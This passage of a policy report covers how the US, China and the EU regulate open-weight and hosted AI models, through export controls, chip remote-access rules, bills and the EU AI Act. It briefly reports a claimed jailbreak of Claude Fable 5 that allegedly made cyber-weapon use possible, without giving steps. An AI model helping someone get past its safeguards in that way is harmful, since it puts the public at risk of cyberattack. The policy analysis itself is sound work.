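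If the malicious email worked against such a model, the vendor would know which customers to warn and could send them a corrected version, but the bank would still have to install it. The vendor also couldn't tell whether the attack had already worked unless the bank shared its logs.

In return, the bank gives up some of the freedom it had with K3. It may be able to fine-tune the model only with the vendor's tools, and outside researchers can't download the weights to look for problems. The bank also can't count on keeping the same version forever, because the licence may end. A bank with a strong engineering team might reasonably prefer K3 for these reasons, but one that has nobody to test a fix in November would probably be better off paying a vendor.

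## Can export controls reach published weights?

US export controls have almost no effect on a model whose weights are already public. The controls generally don't cover published information, and the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which don't need US permission to release them. The US government has more control over unpublished American weights, the chips that Chinese labs need for training, and models that American companies host. In June 2026, it used export law to cut off everyone's access to two hosted models.

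### What counts as an export

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as restrictions on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The main rules for AI are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover chips and machines, as well as "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

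Carrying a drive of unpublished weights from California to Singapore is an ordinary export. If a company gives a Brazilian engineer in California a copy of controlled weights, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, called a "deemed export", unless the engineer is a permanent US resident.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the regulations exclude published information, which the public can get without restrictions on sharing it further, including from open websites. Controlling it would be futile and would hinder research and public debate. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released under the permissive MIT licence, clearly fits this description. Kimi K3's status is slightly less clear because its licence restricts some commercial uses, but anyone can still download the files.

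### The diffusion rule and closed weights

The Biden administration wrote the only US export rule aimed at weights in general. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added some closed models to the control list under the code 4E091. The control covered those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Models with published weights were exempt, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

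The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was high, about 25 times the computation used for DeepSeek's R1. At six operations per active parameter per token, a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also covered some closed weights produced abroad with American technology. It told cloud companies to treat certain requests as red flags, such as a request from a restricted country's firm for help training a controlled model. A developer could avoid the control on weights by publishing the weights.

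BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the bureau formally removed the 4E091 category on 19 November 2026, so the control list no longer has an entry for model weights.

### The June 2026 order

Commerce used a different power against Anthropic. On 12 June, the company received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Both products used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available to a smaller group.

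The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. BIS had previously used such notices to block chip sales to China.

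The two sides gave different reasons for the dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to jailbreak Fable 5 and make a cyber weapon usable. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same.

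Customers had to work out which of their systems depended on the two models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to check automated tools as well as staff logins. A coding tool might send a foreign employee's request to Fable 5 without the employee choosing that model.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any business in any country could run on its own hardware. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call the release a response to the order. The advertising may have been one, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before 12 June. GLM-5.2 was much less capable than Fable 5, with cyber skills closer to those of the older Claude Opus 4.6. But a company that lost access to Fable 5 on Friday could start downloading GLM-5.2 on Saturday, and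 a letter to Anthropic or Z.ai would not remove that copy.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Commerce to ask whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five days later, an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company had built its platform around Fable 5.

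Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, dated 26 June, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

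### Is access to a hosted model an export?

When someone in Paris sends a prompt to Fable 5, the weights stay on the server and only text goes to France. Lawyers agree that handing over the weights would count as releasing technology, but they disagree about whether sending the text does.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to argue that access to Fable 5's answers amounts to access to the model, because a rival could train its own model on those answers (distillation). The essay finds this argument hard to reconcile with BIS's rules. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

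The essay also compares distillation with reverse engineering. Software buyers normally receive object code, which a machine runs, and a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If the risk of reverse engineering doesn't make a program an export, it's hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a chat reply one. Commerce could answer that distillation is now a much bigger practical problem. It may be right, but that would be a reason to change the rule.

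A narrower theory applies export controls to a model's individual answers. Just Security argues that export law applies to information based on its content, regardless of who or what wrote it, so a model that explains how to build a controlled radar part may have exported controlled technology. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers without using jailbreaks. Each produced information that would probably fall under at least one category of the separate US rules for military items. Nobody built the items to check whether the information was correct.

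On this view, the company that runs the model is the exporter because it decides who gets access. It also can't rely on the exclusion for published information, since its model generates each reply for one user. This is a reasonable basis for restricting dangerous answers but a poor one for cutting off every foreign user, since most never ask for anything controlled. Lutnick's letter also named the two models and did not mention particular outputs.

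The provision Commerce cited adds to the doubt, because it concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, while the order covered nearly every foreigner in the world. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use of controlled technology. Members presumably did not think existing law already covered such use.

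The argument that ordinary access is not an export looks stronger. It did little to help Anthropic's customers in June, because the company complied first and put off arguing the point.

### Hosted and downloaded models compared

| What the US might restrict | Does export law cover it? | What happens to people who already have it |
|---|---|---|
| An American hosted model | Disputed, though Commerce did it in June | They can lose access the same day |
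| Unpublished American weights | Yes, if BIS requires a licence | Copies abroad keep working, but passing them on may need a licence |
| Published weights | Generally not | Every copy keeps working |
| Advanced chips | Yes | The chips keep working, but some new uses may need a licence |

The order therefore applied to the model with the better safeguards. Fable 5 had misuse filters, and Anthropic kept its customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. A private copy of GLM-5.2 may have neither filters nor logs. The order would hardly have affected a criminal, but a security team that used Mythos 5 to find flaws lost its best tool for at least two weeks.

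Buyers may also conclude that American hosted models are risky to depend on. William Reinsch, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict US controls have encouraged foreign competitors before, including in night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. He doesn't recommend loose controls either, because then the technology ends up in China and Russia.

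There isn't much evidence yet that the June order made customers switch. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on the routing service OpenRouter grew from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. But most of that growth probably came before June, and low prices could explain a lot of it.

The regulations let BIS loosen a control when buyers can get a comparable item from another country. But BIS judges each item separately, and a new Chinese model can change the comparison within weeks.

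### Where control is still possible

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments could act before the weights are published, control access to the chips, cloud computing and services that a developer or operator needs, and restrict named companies.

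Until an American company publishes its weights, the exclusion for published information doesn't apply to them. BIS could probably require a licence for the release by sending the company an "is informed" letter. Such an order might conflict with the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Another Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse. A US licence requirement also wouldn't stop Moonshot AI and Z.ai from publishing their weights.

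Chips are easier to control than published weights because they are physical, scarce and made by a few companies. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any firm headquartered in China, even if the firm's data centre is elsewhere (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). BIS (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement still applied despite its decision not to enforce the diffusion rule.

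Some chip licences also set conditions on cloud access. BIS rules for one group of licences require the buyer to screen its remote users and the applicant to list those from China, Russia and six other places.

The US government could also require American companies to stop providing services such as hosting, fine-tuning or support for a model. BIS's regulations are a weak tool for this because of how they treat cloud computing. Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, but the law behind them exempts "informational materials", and that exemption might protect published weights.

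Restrictions on a named company, such as the proposed addition of Chinese labs to Commerce's Entity List, would make it harder for that company to buy American chips and tools. They would not affect copies of K3 that other people already have, and Moonshot could still publish its next model on a Chinese website.

### The November rule on remote access

Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips have been able to rent them in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that sells Chinese firms computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect it of passing NVIDIA chips to China.

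A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

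The rule measures computing power in units of total processing performance, roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 12 million units. NVIDIA's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 36,000 units, so the limit equals about 333 B200s.

Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several networked to share work as one. An owner who bought chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese firms may need a licence for the change of use. Data centres already above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

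This design largely avoids the question that complicated the June order. BIS regulates the shipment and use of the chip itself, so it doesn't have to claim that renting out a chip exports anything. BIS can also make a practical threat, since a data centre that ignores the rule may not be able to buy its next generation of American chips. Enforcement will be harder where a Chinese customer hides behind a local company, because the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows.

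The same rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customers are. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Systems that recommend products or posts are also exempt.

### Training a model and running one

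The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. K3 needs at least 16 B200s, so a data centre could rent 20 such set-ups to Chinese customers and stay below the limit.

Running at 40% of their top speed, 333 B200s would complete R1's 4 × 10²⁴ training operations in about 77 days. Moonshot hasn't published the number of training operations for K3. Assuming 30 trillion tokens, its base training would take 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, or about a year on the same chips. A lab with these chips could still train a useful smaller model, but it would struggle to release a new frontier model every few months.

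Renting 333 chips in each of several countries would not solve the problem. Chips that train a single base model have to exchange data constantly, so BIS would probably count the sites as linked. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate with each other. Reinforcement learning falls somewhere in between, since separate machines can generate the practice answers and send them to a central one. That matters because Moonshot got from K3 to K3.1 Pro through post-training alone.

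Whether chip controls have slowed Chinese labs is disputed. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of tightening failed, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed. But it might have narrowed faster without the controls. Shortages of chips and money could each partly explain why MiniMax and Zhipu use so much less computation than Anthropic. The evidence is also harder to interpret because the Chinese government discouraged its labs from buying NVIDIA's H200 after Washington approved limited exports of it.

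Chip rules can also affect organisations with no connection to China's labs. A Malaysian hospital that wants 16 B200s to run a model on its own premises now needs a supplier with a licence, whether the model is American or Chinese. If licensing is slow, the hospital might instead buy Huawei's accelerators, which already support K3.1 Pro.

### China's draft list

China could restrict future Chinese weights much more effectively than the United States can, because it has authority over the developers before they publish. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing.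 The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

The draft would require Chinese companies to get permission before deploying restricted models overseas, but it doesn't cover access through websites, apps and APIs, so they could keep selling access to those models worldwide. Commerce did nearly the reverse in June, when it restricted foreigners' access to a hosted service.

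Suppose Moonshot finishes a K4 in 2027 and the ministry has adopted the draft unchanged. People who already have K3 could keep using it, because its weights have been public since July 2026. K4's weights would be new, so the exemption for public technology probably wouldn't cover them at release. If K4 used a listed technology, Moonshot would apply for a simplified licence before publishing. It could offer K4 through its own API in the meantime, but a bank in Singapore wanting to run it on-premises would have to wait. A private sale of the weights to that bank would presumably also need a licence and not qualify for the simplified procedure.

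Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about three weeks after the draft appeared, which makes the release an early test. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The release suggests the proposal hasn't stopped open publication so far, but it can't show how the ministry would treat a model that matched or beat the best closed models.

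The effect will depend on which models the ministry lists and how quickly it handles applications. If a simplified licence takes a week, few people outside China will notice. If it takes six months, the lag for anyone running these models on their own servers could roughly double, even though API users would have access to the same models from the first day.

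## How has the United States responded?

The United States has restricted Chinese open-weight models mostly inside government. In early December 2026, an American company with no government customers could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on its own servers. Federal officials considered much stronger measures in 2025, and again after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, but backed off both times.

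The United States began by supporting open models. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommended encouraging them, partly because many businesses and agencies hold sensitive data they can't send to the vendor of a closed model. It left developers to decide whether to publish their weights. It also proposed easier access to computing power for startups and academics, and asked the Commerce Department to help small businesses adopt open models.

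The plan called for open models "founded on American values" and told CAISI to test Chinese models for Communist Party censorship. But the best open models were already Chinese. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution on the "huge overlap" between open models and Chinese models. Because of this overlap, a rule against Chinese models would remove most of the strongest open models from the American market, and protecting open models would mean protecting Chinese ones too.

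### The options weighed in 2025

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four measures that officials considered in 2025. The best known was adding Chinese labs to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations it considers a security risk. American suppliers need a hard-to-get licence to send a listed company anything that US export rules cover.

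In 2025, an interagency committee approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. Such approval normally leads to a listing. But the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to a Reuters report cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and a download goes the other way. Axios therefore seems to overstate the effect of a listing when it says that one would effectively cut off American access to a lab's models without a licence. Zhipu (Z.ai) has been on the list since January 2025 and has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. American researchers used GLM-5.3 through several providers without being blocked. A listing might still frighten some of DeepSeek's American customers.

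The second option was a security advisory from the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office, which would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models. The third was an executive order that let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Many hosts would probably have dropped the models, and some of their customers might then have moved to private servers.

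The fourth was a set of Commerce rules based on its power to protect domestic supply chains. Commerce probably used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Unlike the Entity List, it lets Commerce prohibit transactions inside the United States, so it is the most plausible legal basis for a real ban.

According to Axios, officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the time K3 appeared.

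### The argument after Kimi K3

K3's release revived the idea of a ban within days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" if Chinese firms' covert distillation amounted to theft, according to Axios. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles spent weeks debating how far to go, with options including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. At one point the White House favoured banning particular models rather than imposing a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

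The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were citing national security to press for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. However, OpenAI signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, and SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release* mentions a paper in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that his company had ever wanted open models banned. The lobbying claims come largely from unnamed officials, so it is hard to know exactly what either company asked for.

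Executives at NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued on the other side. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models in his first post on X, on 24 July, and the company's alliance for open security tools grew to more than 230 members. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of trying to get the government to eliminate their competition. These opponents had commercial motives too. NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open-weight models through their cloud services.

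After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that no new Entity List designations had followed by mid-October, and there is no sign that any had by early December.

| Measure | When officials considered it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entries for DeepSeek and others | 2025 and July 2026 | A committee agreed in 2025, but Commerce has not acted |
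| Security advisory | 2025 | Shelved, though three agencies issued one on distillation in September 2026 |
| Liability for US hosts | 2025 | No order |
| Supply-chain rules | 2025 | Drafts only |
| Sanctions on developers | Summer 2026 | Threats only |
| Ban on cloud dealings | Summer 2026 | No ban |
| Bans on named models | Summer 2026 | None for private users |

Warnings can still change what companies do. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, who predicted that the government would create just enough regulatory risk to make banks and other regulated firms back away. He thought too much risk would also scare off the big cloud companies and send startups to "sketchier providers". A bank's lawyers might well advise against K3 because of Bessent's post alone.

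### The voluntary review and its exemption

The administration's main policy on frontier models, a June 2026 executive order, barely addresses open weights. It calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

In practice, the review has been less voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to release to everyone at launch. At the government's request, OpenAI first released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

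The White House has not published the framework, so its treatment of open models is known only from press reports, which differ slightly. Axios reports a clause saying that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports a broader exemption for open-weight models made by US companies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* interprets the exclusion as also covering Chinese models, and attributes it partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and a new startup lobby, the Little Tech Association.

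A clause that protects open-weight models only after release would still let the government test them beforehand, while an exemption from the whole review would let a company such as Meta publish a frontier-class model that no government tester had seen. Review before release is more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a company can withdraw a hosted model if testers find a problem after release.

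CAISI can still test published weights, and it assessed K3 before its weights were released, but it has no guaranteed access to models before release. The largest gap in testing is probably in biology and chemistry, because few outsiders have the expertise or permission to test a model's knowledge about weapons, whereas security firms can run hacking tests on any model they download. The reported framework also does not require developers of open models to test a copy that has been trained not to refuse requests.

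Chinese labs were never likely to take part in the framework. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". In an August letter released by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), some senators called the administration's handling of American models "ad hoc and unpredictable" and said it increased the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

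According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It is unclear whether the requirement applies to developers of open-weight models.

### Bans on government use

The first government bans targeted DeepSeek's app. Texas banned it from state devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. These bans are poorly suited to downloaded models, because a state agency could run R1 on its own server, or use a copy hosted by an American company, without installing the app.

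The wording of federal restrictions has become broader. In January 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", which would include a local copy. The annual defence act that became law in December 2025 also goes beyond an app ban. It requires the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which covers the weights wherever they run.

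Two proposals from 2026 would extend this to other developers and to products built on their models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", and from buying software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Gottheimer had sponsored a bill against DeepSeek's app on government devices in early 2025, but the new bill covers the models themselves.

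The other proposal is section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027. It would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba. Zhou explains that it also covers models substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

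| Rule | DeepSeek's own app | R1 on an agency's server | An American product built on a Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State device bans of early 2025 | Yes | Probably not | No |
| 2026 defence act (Defense Department) | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| China FIREWALL Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 1651 (proposed, Defense Department) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if "substantially" derived |

Under section 1651, the Pentagon could not use Cursor's Composer 2, because Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5. It also could not use the Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, even though Meta trained the base model. Harder cases will depend on how officials interpret the word "substantially". For example, an American lab might use a few thousand of K3's answers among millions of training examples, and officials would have to decide whether that is enough. They would also have to rely on suppliers to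 disclose it, since nobody can reliably detect a small amount of copied training data from the finished weights.

The Pentagon has a separate list of companies that it says work with China's military. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the list has grown to 188 firms and that the Pentagon could no longer contract directly with them from 30 June. Alibaba denied any military ties and threatened to sue. The ban does little to limit the use of open weights, because people can download Alibaba's Qwen for free without a contract with the company.

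### Bills in Congress

Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare the proposals but don't discuss open weights, and the sponsors' announcement of one, the SAFE AI Act, doesn't mention them either. The proposals' effect on downloadable models must therefore be inferred partly from the powers they would create.

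Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If publishing weights counts as release, the regulator could stop an American developer from publishing them, after which it could no longer prevent the model from spreading.

The SAFE AI Act, which exists only as a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. This authority would have little effect once a model's weights were public.

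The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a company downloads an American open-weight model, fine-tunes it and connects it to the internet, and the agent breaks into another company's network. The developer would have no logs, couldn't have intervened and may not recognise the altered model. If the final text still holds the developer responsible, few American companies would risk publishing a strong model. If it shifts liability to whoever modified the model, someone would have to prove which change caused the attack.

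Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would have required model cards, risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Its text weighs the catastrophic risk of a model "made available or used" in commerce against the model's expected benefits (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Publishing weights makes a model available in the ordinary sense, so an auditor would presumably have to count the harm done by people who remove its safeguards.

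The AI Kill Switch Act is a narrower bill but would restrict open weights much more. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). No developer can do that to a copy on someone else's server, so unless the bill makes an exception, it would in effect prohibit publishing the weights of any model it covers.

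A 2025 bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, expressly counted open-source release as deployment and prohibited it unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme.

All of these bills work best on American developers, since Moonshot can post its weights on a Chinese website without Washington's approval. If the law gave a regulator power over distributors, the regulator could order American hosts and Hugging Face to remove the files, which would make the model less convenient to get. The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

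### California and New York

State law already covers some open-weight releases. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, report on each new model before deploying it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

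The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which fits publishing weights. It doesn't prohibit publication or require approval for it. Developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but this duty ends when the weights are released. The incident-reporting rule is less effective for open models, because a developer may never hear about an attack run from a private server.

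Kimi K3 probably falls below SB 53's threshold. By the earlier rough estimate, its base training used 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. Post-training also counts towards the total, so K3.1 Pro would be closer, but it would reach the threshold only if the extra training used more than four times as much computation as the base model did. A law meant for the most dangerous models could therefore miss one of the strongest downloadable models because its developer trained it efficiently.

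An operator that fine-tunes a large model doesn't become a frontier developer under SB 53 unless the computing power it uses itself meets the law's threshold. A hospital that adapts an American model to its own notes therefore doesn't have to file anything under the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's approach, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law bans Chinese models or treats open weights as a separate category.

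### Building American open models

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found in November that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models and that the United States lacks a competitive alternative at a similar price and performance. During their investigation, the committees sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Their first recommendations are to build an American alternative and find out which models companies are running.

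The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The committees argue that models would be even harder to trace because companies adapt and rename them. They also cite attacks on several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

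Direct federal funding for open models has been modest. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and NVIDIA committed $152 million, about half of it public, for the Allen Institute for AI, maker of the Olmo models, to build open models for science. NVIDIA has put roughly $800 million into one startup, Reflection AI, and in October was discussing a larger investment or hiring the startup's core team.

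Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. It has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token, and is meant for coding and agent tasks. At 4 bits each, the weights would take about 250 GB, so two 192 GB cards could hold them, whereas K3 needs 16. Many organisations that could never run K3 could therefore run Beam, although a much smaller model will usually be less capable.

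Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December and pitched it as an American alternative to the Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. A defence contractor that must avoid Chinese models can now run a recent American one on its own machines, but will probably get somewhat worse code than a competitor using K3.1 Pro.

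## How have the EU, China, the UK and others responded?

The European Union puts legal duties on the developers of open-weight models, wherever those developers are based. China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public, and the United Kingdom tests models without licensing them. In all three, a company that runs a downloaded model for its own staff has few duties specific to AI, at least until late 2027.

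### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of work. A company that develops such a model and makes it available in the EU is the model's "provider". Posting weights for Europeans to download counts as making the model available, so the Act can cover Moonshot AI even if the company has no office or server in Europe.

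Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators and give product makers the information they need to build on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's guidelines, in a copy posted by PPC Land (2025), exempt open-source models from the documentation duties under certain conditions, but the copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory. NVIDIA lists K3's training data as undisclosed, which suggests that Moonshot hasn't published a full summary.

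According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute it without commercial restrictions, which rules out charging for commercial use. GLM-5.2's MIT licence meets this requirement, but K3's probably doesn't, because large companies that resell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

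The exemption doesn't apply at all if a model poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of serious harm on a large scale. It was meant to spare developers paperwork when an open release already gives outsiders much of the same information. Publishing the weights of a very capable model doesn't make the model less dangerous, and the developer can no longer withdraw it.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that make it a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, and can submit evidence that its model is an exception, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

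R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the threshold for the EU's rules on the riskiest models. K3 is probably above it. Its base training would have used about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations if Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, and even 16 trillion would have been enough to reach the threshold. The EU's rules therefore probably cover K3, but California's probably don't.

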